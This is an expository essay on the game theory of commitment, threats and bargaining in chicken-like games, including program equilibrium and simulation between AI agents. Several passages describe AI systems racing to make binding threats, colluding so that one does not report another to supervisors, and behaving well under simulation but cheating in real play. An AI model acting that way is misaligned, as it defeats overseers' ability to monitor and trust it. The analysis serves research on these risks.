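Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish how accurately animals read a cue from how well the cue predicts strength. Rams can settle a contest by horn size even if it poorly predicts who would win a fight, as long as both can tell whose horns are larger. If they misjudge the difference, both may escalate.

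The same applies to a traffic light. Suppose each driver independently misreads it with probability *e*. They crash when the driver on red sees green and the driver on green reads it correctly, which happens with probability *e*(1 − *e*). At an error rate of about 2.9%, this equals 1/36, so they crash as often as in the mixed equilibrium and average the same payoff of 8/3. Each driver still does better by obeying than by disobeying until the error rate reaches about 9%. Between those two rates, drivers would keep obeying the light even though it leaves them worse off than the mixed equilibrium.

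### Stable but unfair

A light that always shows green to the main road also meets the conditions for obedience. Drivers on the main road get 5 every time and those on the side road get 1, but a side-road driver who disobeyed would get −9. A driver who sees green a fraction *g* of the time averages 1 + 4*g*. If *g* is below 5/12, that driver would prefer the mixed equilibrium but can't bring it about alone by disobeying. Similarly, Schelling thought the white line dividing a road could be well off centre before drivers on the narrower side gained by ignoring it.

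An unfair rule can still break down if it leaves the animals it disfavours with little to lose. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, considered animals that need a territory to breed, where territories last and vacancies are rare. An intruder that always respects owners will probably leave no offspring, so it risks little by fighting, even to the death. Grafen called this the desperado effect. In chicken, it means the payoff for yielding is so close to the payoff for a crash that a chance of winning is worth the risk. A rule that favours older animals is less likely to break down, because young animals that survive will benefit from it later. Kokko and colleagues likewise found that full respect for owners is stable when fights are dangerous and many owners die of other causes, which leaves vacancies for those who wait.

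### Ignoring the signal

A driver has reason to stop at a red light only if the driver on green will go. Running the red is a gamble, like making a commitment that the other side may not see. By the same arithmetic, it is worthwhile if the chance that the driver on green notices and brakes in time is above 5/7. Against someone who always brakes, a driver who ignores every red light gets 5 at every meeting and leaves the other with 1, so adding a yielding rule to the traffic light lets one driver exploit the other under an arrangement that was fair.

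Braking less reliably would remove the temptation to run red lights, but it would also mean hitting people who ran the light by mistake. Penalties can remove the temptation without causing those collisions. If the average penalty for running a red light, in fines or other sanctions, is more than four points, stopping is the better option even when the other driver always brakes.

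## Theory: what happens when both sides bind themselves

A driver who throws away the steering wheel wins a game of chicken only if the other driver can still steer. If both have thrown theirs away, neither can swerve and each gets −9. Schelling's bargainers both end up committed by bad luck, because their letters cross in the post. Economists later found that rational bargainers would often take that risk knowingly.

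### Incompatible demands

Crawford (1982) was the first to formalize Schelling's argument, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Dutta (2011) gives a simpler version in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Two players divide a pie of size 1, and each announces a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands total 1 or less, each player gets what they asked for plus half of anything left over. If they total more than 1, each player either sticks to their demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both stick to their demands, both get nothing.

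A player making a demand doesn't know how much they will lose if they later back down. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote Schelling's example of union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, so that they would lose their positions if they settled for less. Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their demands, public opinion could have favored either side. It favored Hazare, who could then no longer retreat without losing credibility with a huge following. The government had less to lose and backed down.

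In the simplest version of the model, backing down costs nothing with probability 1 − *q*. With probability *q* it costs more than the whole pie, so the player is stuck. After a clash, each player learns only their own cost. Suppose *q* is 1/4, and A and B both plan to demand half. If A demands just under 0.7 instead, there are four possibilities:

- A is stuck and B is free (probability 3/16): B backs down and A gets 0.7.
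- A is free and B is stuck (3/16): A backs down and gets 0.5.
- Both are free (9/16): both back down, and A gets 0.6 after they split the difference.
- Both are stuck (1/16): A gets nothing.

A's average is about 0.56, more than the half A would get from an equal split. B backs down when free because holding firm would risk a clash with a stuck opponent. An equal split is therefore not an equilibrium, and the same calculation applies for any *q* below 1/2. Dutta proves that when *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. For higher values of *q*, some equilibria still have the players making incompatible demands and losing the whole pie with probability *q*².

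Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) studied commitments that bargainers make deliberately, at a small cost, and cannot revoke. If one side has claimed the whole surplus, the other does best to save the cost of committing and take what is left. If one side stays flexible, the other does best to claim everything. In each of the two equilibria without randomness, one side gets the entire surplus. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the two sides probably fail to agree.

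A simple version shows how bad this can be. Suppose that a player who commits claims the whole pie, and that committing always loses that player 1% of the pie's value. Two uncommitted players split the pie equally, and two committed players clash and get none of it. If the other side commits with probability *p*, committing is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.01 and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)/2. These are equal when *p* is 98%, so the two sides clash about 96% of the time and each expects 1% of the pie. Reducing the loss from committing makes matters worse, because each side becomes more willing to commit.

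Miettinen and Perea explain why unreliable commitments can do more damage than reliable ones. A player has no reason to oppose a commitment that is certain to hold, but if it might fail, the player may gamble on being the only one whose commitment succeeds. Suppose each attempt works nine times in ten. Against an opponent who tries to claim everything, waiting is worth 0.05 and making the same attempt is worth 0.095, less its small cost. Against an opponent who waits, an attempt is worth 0.95 and waiting is worth 0.5. Whatever the other side does, each side therefore does better by attempting to commit, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and they clash 81% of the time. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022), a survey of later work, gives as its main finding that costly commitments with uncertain success may make inefficiency unavoidable.

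These results depend on commitments being equally likely to hold whatever the players demand. Dutta also considers a model in which the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to stick to their demands. The more A demands, the less B has to lose by sticking, so a larger demand strengthens B's commitment. The same applies in reverse, which restrains both players. If they face the same uncertain cost, they never disagree in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, the same holds as long as those costs tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution.

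Chicken is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's model than to Dutta's. A driver cannot moderate a commitment to stand firm in the way that a union leader can moderate a wage claim to leave the employer room to retreat. A driver who has no steering wheel is also equally committed whatever the other driver stands to lose.

### Committing before a game of chicken

Suppose that before a game of chicken with the usual payoffs, each player secretly decides whether to commit to standing firm or to wait. A player who waits then sees whether the other has committed, and yields if so. If neither has committed, they play the mixed equilibrium, worth 8/3 to each. The choice between committing and waiting has these payoffs:

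| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 5 | 2.67, 2.67 |

This is another game of chicken, played one stage earlier. It has two equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits, and the players have the same difficulty in choosing between them as before. If the other side commits with probability *p*, a player expects:

- from committing, −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*
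- from waiting, 1*p* + (8/3)(1 − *p*) = 8/3 − 5*p*/3

A player gains by committing only if *p* is below 7/37, or about 0.19. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player commits with that probability and has an expected payoff of about 2.35, compared with 2.67 if nobody could commit. The risk of a crash rises from 2.8% to 5.4%. About two-thirds of crashes happen because both players have committed, and the rest happen when both waited.

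A worse crash makes players more careful. With a crash payoff of −99, each player commits only about one time in fifty, and the risk of a crash is less than one in a thousand. That is still twice what the risk would be if nobody could commit.

The chance to commit can also undermine a shared rule. Suppose two uncommitted players would follow a fair traffic light, worth 3 to each. Choosing whether to commit or wait then has the same payoffs as the original game, so in the symmetric equilibrium each player commits one time in six, before seeing the light. They average 8/3 and crash once in 36 meetings, as they would without the light. The light keeps its value only if players can't commit before they see it, or if they expect others not to.

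### Commitment races

In these calculations the players have only one chance to commit. If they can choose when to commit, each wants to do it before learning that the other already has. Kokotajlo (2019) called this a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem* and argued that advanced AI systems might get caught in one. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite too many further threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

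Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn about each other and make their choices, not to clock time. An agent that commits in January and one that commits in June are in the same position if neither knew about the other's commitment. If the June agent has read about the January commitment, it will yield. Knowing about other agents can therefore be a disadvantage, and an agent that sees this has a reason to commit before it has thought much about them. All of them would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

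A driver who wears a blindfold can't see the other driver throw away a steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by doing it. But a blindfold that the other driver can see is also a commitment, because it binds the wearer to act on what they already believe. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each believes the other will probably yield, both will drive straight and crash.

Kokotajlo's main example involves two AI systems that want only to protect themselves. Each thinks about game theory and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. They define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

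Both solutions are standard proposals for a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose A and B must share 60 hectares of land. A could use all of it, but B could use only 30. The Nash solution gives them 30 each, since 30 × 30 is more than the product of any other division. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 40 to A and 20 to B, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B the Nash standard, they claim 70 hectares between them, and each has sworn to punish the other's claim. If they had adopted each other's standards, they would have claimed only 50 and left ten unclaimed. Neither side intended to exploit anyone, and both rules would have worked well against an opponent with the same definition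 of fairness.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that this is little reassurance because people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she could have made any threat credible. A program might be able to do this by altering its own code. It might also find it easier to prove its commitment to others, and have less reason to care about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. He has shown how such a race could start, and the calculation above shows that even two careful players may commit at once, but neither shows how often agents would rather commit than find out more.

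### Making excessive demands unprofitable

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a rational agent has to give in to whoever commits first. He uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair and the proposer insists on keeping $6, he will accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, however early or firmly they make the demand.

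The same policy can work in chicken. Suppose the fair outcome is worth 3 to each player. If an agent yields to a committed opponent with probability *r*, the opponent expects 5*r* − 9(1 − *r*) = 14*r* − 9, which is less than 3 if *r* is below 6/7. An agent that stands firm slightly more than one time in seven therefore makes commitment worse for the opponent than the fair outcome. If the opponent commits anyway, the agent averages about −3/7, compared with 1 if it always yielded. Standing firm against a committed opponent in chicken causes a crash, whereas refusing an offer in the ultimatum game costs the responder only a few dollars.

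Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how often opponents test it. Suppose an agent known to give in would always face a committed opponent and get 1. An agent with Yudkowsky's policy gets 3 from opponents who are deterred and an average of −3/7 from those who are not, so it does better on average if fewer than 7/12 of its opponents are undeterred. A worse crash lowers this threshold only slightly. With a crash payoff of −99, the agent has to refuse only about one time in 52, and however bad the crash is, a test never reduces its expected payoff by more than two points.

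Opponents can misread such rare refusals, as they can other random commitments. If an agent refuses one time in 52, an opponent that watches fifty tests has a 38% chance of seeing no refusals. The policy works best between agents that can inspect each other's rules or that already expect this kind of resistance.

Kokotajlo replied that his argument was about consequentialists in a narrow sense, which excludes agents that turn down offers they would gain by accepting. He agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these conflicts well, but he was less confident about the AI systems people will actually build. Textbook accounts of rationality mostly prescribe making the best reply to what others do, and developers might deliberately build an agent that reasons this way. A system might also reason this way early in its development and commit itself before it learned anything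 better.

Others in the same discussion objected that the policy deters only opponents who respond to it. An opponent may have bound itself to an excessive demand because it expects anyone who compromises to lose bargaining power, which is much the same reason that Yudkowsky's agent refuses such a demand. It could even decide to punish agents whose idea of fairness differs from its own, to push them towards its standard. Each agent then tries to change the other's policy, and neither adapts. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent that never gives in to threats can still suffer when others carry them out, even if they gain nothing by doing so. One critic would therefore leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable systems and concentrate now on safe Pareto improvements, which are agreed changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off.

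Yudkowsky's policy limits the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. In the land example, suppose A demands 40 hectares and B thinks A should get 30. B accepts the demand with a probability just under 75%, so that A gets just under 30 hectares on average. The two fail to agree about a quarter of the time, whereas two agents that had sworn to fight over any excess would fail every time.

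*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes another form of graded punishment. It argues that there is no real hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before looking at the other's commitment. In its view, both sides should then aim for an obvious compromise, such as half of a pie, and punish small excesses lightly. In its example, each side claims 51% and destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%, so both end up with 47%.

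Under this rule, each side loses three percentage points for every point that both claim above half. Small errors do limited harm, but if both claimed two-thirds, neither would get anything. The rule also needs something divisible, and a player in a single game of chicken can't yield slightly. The essayist soon reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who had committed without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some fights, and the exception could not encourage people to commit if they didn't know about it. But if many agents added it, a player who committed without thinking would win, and the race to commit would start again.

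### Being known to ignore threats

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a simpler defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined people who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves, and who are transparent, meaning that others can see their dispositions. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats even when doing so is worse for them, because the others would believe every threat and give in. To protect themselves, the others would become threat-ignorers. A threat-fulfiller gains nothing by threatening someone who is visibly certain to ignore the threat, and would then have to carry it out.

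In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and uses it to enslave the other. The slave ends this by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Then the bomb's owner briefly forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb goes off.

Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, because the benefit was large and nearly certain and the risk was small. But he thought refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, since it was disastrous for the slave and better for nobody. So it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. In chicken, a driver may likewise have good reason to become someone who never gives way to threats, and still have good reason to yield when the other car is clearly not going to stop. But the disposition gives no protection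 if others expect the driver to reconsider at that point.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier instead judged a plan by whether someone who carries on with it can expect to do better than if they had never adopted it. A farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with their own passes this test. Even after the neighbour has helped, keeping the promise leaves the farmer better off than if they had made no arrangement. A failed threat does not pass, because carrying it out leaves the person who made it worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out some failed threats, but he gave up that view.

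If everyone reasoned as Gauthier recommended, nobody would carry out a failed threat and few people would make one. But his test also counts against ignoring a threat that is certain to be carried out. A driver who refuses to yield to a car without a steering wheel gets −9, while one who had never adopted such a policy would get 1. Gauthier's test works for people who can still choose when it is time to act, but it has no effect on a machine that can't.

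Parfit's island example also contains the beginnings of a commitment race. Parfit notes that the bomb's owner foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any change in the slave's dispositions. If the owner had made that threat in time, the slave would have got them both killed by becoming a threat-ignorer. The slave's defence depends on who fixes a disposition first, and on whether the other side notices and remembers it.

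### Commitments that can change

Binding oneself for a shorter time, or less tightly, may reduce these risks. Miettinen and Perea analysed bargaining in which players take turns making offers. Before each offer, both can commit to rejecting anything below a certain share, at a small cost that rises with the share. These commitments expire at the end of the round. The players always agree at once. The player about to make an offer has no reason to commit, because they can wait to see what the other has committed to, offer exactly that, and keep the rest. The other player commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait another round. If each round of delay reduces the value of what they are dividing by a tenth, the proposer's share approaches about 47% and the responder's about 53% as the number of rounds grows and the commitment costs shrink towards zero.

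Expiry helps here because everyone knows who makes the next offer, so one side clearly does better by staying flexible. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested a one-round version with 12 euros at stake. The theory predicted that proposers would not commit and that responders would commit to taking 10 euros. Both groups tended instead to commit to an equal split, and almost all of them reached agreement in the later rounds of the experiment. Fairness, which the basic theory leaves out, seems to have given them a focal point.

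In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur considers players who are unsure whether their commitments will hold. As both sides' commitments weaken, every equilibrium approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for differences in bargaining power. Weak commitments can therefore bring the players close to a compromise, whereas the nearly reliable ones in the earlier example often led to conflict.

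Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for agents that might bind themselves before they understand their situation. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best according to its original beliefs, even after it has learned more. Kokotajlo compares adopting this approach to making a whole set of commitments at once. An open-minded updateless agent makes an exception for possibilities it had never thought of. When it becomes aware of one, it switches to the policy it would have chosen at the outset had it known of that possibility.

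The usual illustration is a game of chicken in which the opponent moves first, after predicting exactly what the agent will do. The agent assumes that the opponent will make the best reply to this prediction. Always standing firm then looks like the best policy, since such an opponent will foresee it and yield. But some opponents stand firm whatever they predict, and the agent discovers this possibility only when it sees its opponent do so. An ordinary updateless agent would still stand firm, and the two would crash.

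With the usual payoffs, suppose the open-minded agent decides that it should have given such stubborn opponents a probability of *x*. Always standing firm would then have been worth 5 − 14*x*, while yielding whenever the opponent stands firm would have been worth 1, because normal opponents would also have taken advantage of that policy. The agent switches to yielding if *x* is above 2/7, or about 29%. If *x* is lower, it stands firm and crashes, even though it now knows what kind of opponent it has met.

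Open-mindedness therefore corrects commitments that rested on a serious oversight, but it doesn't prevent every crash. A normal opponent that predicts the switch can also win by imitating a stubborn one. Defenders of the proposal accept that it leaves the agent open to some exploitation, but argue that an agent should prefer the policy it would have chosen with a fuller understanding. This seems reasonable for an agent that has probably overlooked something important, but an agent that already has a good idea of whom it will meet gives up more bargaining power and gains less.

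### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol would let agents withdraw commitments for a limited time. Its name comes from the idea of a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it, giving them a last chance to catch it. Agents publish their commitments on a shared register, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before then, its owner submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and reveals that decision only after the deadline. An agent that published later may make its decision depend on an earlier agent's, but by default the earlier agent can't do the same.

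Suppose the delay is one minute, and one second into the contest Alice commits to standing firm. Bob hasn't seen this and makes the same commitment a second later. Without the protocol, they would be certain to crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob's lapses and he yields. With the usual payoffs, Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 1.

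Like a traffic light, the register determines which side goes and which yields. This is fair if each side is equally likely to commit first, but unfair if Alice always has the faster connection. Both sides still race to commit first, but losing the race no longer leads to a collision. The delay also gives them time to discover that their commitments conflict, which may not be obvious outside simple games. An additional rule lets them replace a hasty outcome with one that both prefer.

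Bob could still decide to stand firm unconditionally, either hoping to frighten Alice into withdrawing or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also get round the delay by publicly announcing its final decision and paying a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it, so that others would believe it before the deadline. The most serious problem for the protocol is that an agent could bind itself outside the register. The proposal relies on most agents using the same register and penalising those who don't, and an agent that already has a faster or more credible way to commit would have little reason to join.

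## Theory: agents whose rules can be read or simulated

A driver who throws away the steering wheel shows the other driver only that the car will go straight. A computer program can reveal much more, because another program may be able to read its source code or run a copy of it before deciding what to do. Doing so reveals how the program would respond to any opponent, including the one inspecting it.

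### Programs that compare texts

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it picks an action for its owner. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one.

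Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched ends up worse off than if both had cooperated. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

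A similar program for chicken needs two instructions:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, look at a coin toss that both programs can see. On heads, player 1 stands firm and player 2 yields. On tails, they swap.
2. If the texts differ at all, stand firm.

Two copies of the program never crash, because a shared coin decides which one yields. Each yields half the time and averages 3 with the usual payoffs. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the original program stands firm against it. The copies have to share the coin, as drivers share a traffic light, because with separate coins they would average 0. If the program always yielded to its copies, two copies could each wait for the other to go first.

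Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, whether or not they randomize, as long as each gets at least the payoff the other could hold it to. In chicken that minimum is 1. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) extended the result to outcomes that need a shared coin. In one example, two players who both fight get 2 each, a lone fighter gets 10 while the other gets 0, and both get 0 if neither fights. With separate coins, the highest average payoff both can get is about 3.1, but a shared coin that picks one of them to fight gives each an average of 5.

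The players don't need a trusted third party to toss the coin. Each can submit a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the result is heads if the two bits match. As long as one player picks at random, the odds are even whatever the other does.

Kalai and colleagues wrote about commitment devices in general, including lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements, and they had to exclude circular rules. For example, if two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Chicken has a milder version of the problem. If two drivers each commit to doing the opposite of what the other does, either could win, and their rules don't determine which. The solution is to make each device respond to the other device, for example to the text of the advertisement, instead of to the resulting action, so that every pair of devices has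 exactly one outcome.

The devices in their theorem are also voluntary. A player may ignore them and play the original game, and the other side's device can't detect which action that player has chosen. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends this work to players with private information. It describes games in which the players can reach an efficient outcome only if what they reveal can depend on the other side's commitment.

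### Too many equilibria

None of this determines which program to write. If the shared coin lands heads 90% of the time, player 1 averages 4.6 and player 2 averages 1.4. Player 2 still does better by submitting the matching program than by submitting any other, so this is also an equilibrium. The same is true for every other weighting of the coin. Even two programs that crash with their copies one time in six, and otherwise yield, are in equilibrium, because each player averages 1 and neither could get more by switching.

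The two programmers therefore have to agree on a text beforehand, and they have the same reasons to disagree as the two drivers had. If one submits a program with a fair coin and the other submits the same program with a coin weighted 60 to 40, the texts differ, so both programs stand firm and each player gets −9. An extra space in one text would have the same effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players lose only the benefits of cooperation when their texts don't match, but in chicken their commitments are incompatible and they crash.

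### Proofs and simulations

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. Later work looks for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written.

One approach uses proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted length is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that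 both programs cooperate. A proof of it would make it true, because each program cooperates once it finds such a proof.

The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it also applies to chicken. Suppose a program yields if it can prove that its opponent will yield, and otherwise stands firm. Two copies of this program will yield to each other, and each player gets 3. The program never yields to a firm opponent, so it can't be exploited, but it crashes with every program that always stands firm.

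A more cautious program would reverse the default and yield unless it can prove that the other will yield. Two copies of this program also both yield. If either could prove that the other would yield, both could, and both would stand firm. The proved statement would then be false, which is impossible in a sound proof system. But a program that always stands firm gets 5 against this program, just as it would against one that always yields.

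The second approach is to run the other program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. Cooper and colleagues study programs that avoid the problem by acting without simulating the opponent a small fraction of the time. A version for chicken might yield 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after 20 programs on average, and both always yield. A program that always stood firm would get an average payoff of −8.3 against this one.

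This method works on programs that are too complicated to interpret, and it treats two programs alike if they act alike. It gets harder with more players. If each program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

Real agents often know something about each other without being able to read each other's full program. They may be able to ask each other questions, or know only that the same company made them both. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for what the other might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when more successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues consider this a danger, because some methods for supervising AI systems rely on one system reporting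 another, and cooperating systems may not report each other.

In chicken, the effect of transparency depends much more on who can read whom.

### When only one side can read

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In its main example, which is about trust, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines and neither side gains anything.

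Bobble then shares enough source code for Alice to test the assistant at a cost of $7,000. If she always tested it, Bobble would always make it cooperate. But then testing would waste her money, so she would stop, which would tempt Bobble to cheat. In the equilibrium with trade, Bobble's assistant defects 7% of the time. Alice tests it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. Her average gain is $16,250 whether or not she tests, and Bobble's is $25,000.

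Alice has to test five times out of six to leave Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating, whatever a test costs, because Bobble's payoffs don't depend on the price. The price instead affects how often Bobble cheats. At $1,000 a test, Bobble cheats only 1% of the time, and above $20,000 the arrangement is no longer worth anything to Alice.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation makes improvements of this kind possible whenever the only obstacle is that the simulated player can't be trusted. In other games it can hurt the player who uses it. Their commitment game has these payoffs, with the reader choosing the row:

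| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with L whatever the reader does, so the reader plays D and gets 2. If the column player knows that the reader will look before choosing, it can play R instead. The reader's best reply is then U, which gives the column player 2 instead of 1 and lowers the reader's payoff from 2 to 1. The reader would be better off without the ability to look, even if looking used no resources.

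Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners can start a business worth 100 to each. The second partner will keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The first could guess the password and steal the money, but with 456,976 possibilities and prison for a wrong guess, it isn't worth trying. If the first partner can simulate the second choosing a password, the theft becomes easy. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so each misses out on the 100.

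### Leading the reader in chicken

In chicken, a player who is certain to read the opponent's program and make the best reply becomes the follower. The opponent, as leader, does best by submitting a program that always stands firm, which gives the opponent a payoff of 5 and the reader a payoff of 1. Reading removes the risk of a crash, but also the equilibrium in which the reader wins. Kovařík and colleagues note that how much the reader loses depends on which equilibrium the two players would otherwise have reached.

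The reader is weak because it is certain to look at its opponent's program. If it sometimes stands firm without looking, it may miss the opponent's commitment to stand firm, as a driver may not see the other throw away the steering wheel. The reader must then look more than five times in seven for standing firm to be better for the opponent than yielding. If the reader is known to look less often than that, the opponent has a reason to yield.

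This behaviour can be an equilibrium without any further commitment if reading lowers the reader's payoff. For example, if each reading takes off half a point, in one equilibrium the reader looks five times in seven and otherwise stands firm without looking, while the opponent submits a firm program only 5% of the time. The reader averages 4.3 points, the opponent averages 1, and they crash in about 1.4% of meetings. There is still another equilibrium, in which the opponent always stands firm and the reader yields without looking, so the players still face the question of which equilibrium to expect.

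All of this assumes that the program shown is the one that will play. Kovařík and colleagues point out that its owner might supply fake code or change it afterwards, and that a capable agent may be able to tell a simulation from the real game. In the trust game, such an agent would behave well in simulation and cheat later. In chicken, it would stand firm in simulation. If its opponent believed the result and yielded, the agent would have no reason to behave differently in the real game, so the bluff would never be discovered.

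### Reading the odds but not the draw

A program may also use random numbers that nobody can predict. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when an agent reading such a program can learn only its probabilities, in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. In their example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a $100,000 loan. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. Alice can inspect the robot for $2,000.

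If Bob's robot always cooperated, he could gain by lowering its cooperation rate to 99%, because Alice would still lend after inspecting it and he would sometimes keep the $100,000. He could lower the rate further to 85%, where her average gain from lending equals the $2,000 that the inspection cost. He could go even lower, because she has already spent that money when she decides whether to lend. The lowest rate at which lending doesn't lose money on average is 100/120, or about 83%.

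Bob can set the robot at that rate, which makes it barely trustworthy. Alice then gains nothing from the loan and can't recover the cost of inspecting the robot, so she doesn't inspect. Without inspections, Bob does best with a robot that always defects, so Alice refuses to lend. The 2024 paper proves a similar result for every game where the simulated player sees the reader's move before acting. If the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both, reading its probabilities cannot produce a new equilibrium that benefits both players.

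The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement in which each of them earns $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Full trust is now her best choice only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 (about 88%) of the time. Below that rate she switches to partial trust, which cuts Bob's average gain from about $29,000 to $12,000, so he doesn't lower the rate any further. At 88%, Alice still gains about $5,900 on average, which is more than an inspection costs.

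In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice inspects about 30% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without inspecting. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

The collapse does not happen in two other kinds of game. In one, the players must choose the same project as well as trust each other, and Alice can read the program to learn which project Bob's robot will choose. The other depends on privacy, as in the password example. A partner who can read only the probabilities learns that the password is random, which doesn't help in guessing it, so the business can go ahead.

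In chicken, hiding the random draw does not give this protection to the player who reads the opponent's program, because the opponent's best program always stands firm and makes no random draw.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Readable programs can support many agreements, but players who each expect to win will still refuse a fair coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced safe Pareto improvements, which avoid this problem because they leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have been played.

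Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which chicken has the usual payoffs but player 2 has a third action, conceding. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never concede without an agreement, since yielding always gives at least 1. But conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, compared with at most 6 in ordinary chicken, so the players have two extra points to divide by agreement.

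Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement. Each will write "firm" or "yield" on a piece of paper, and they will reveal the papers together. The words have no effect of their own, but the agreement specifies what the players must then do:

| Player 1 writes | Player 2 writes | What they must do | New payoffs | Payoffs in chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Firm | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both yield | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |
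| Firm | Yield | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Yield | Firm | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Yield | Yield | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

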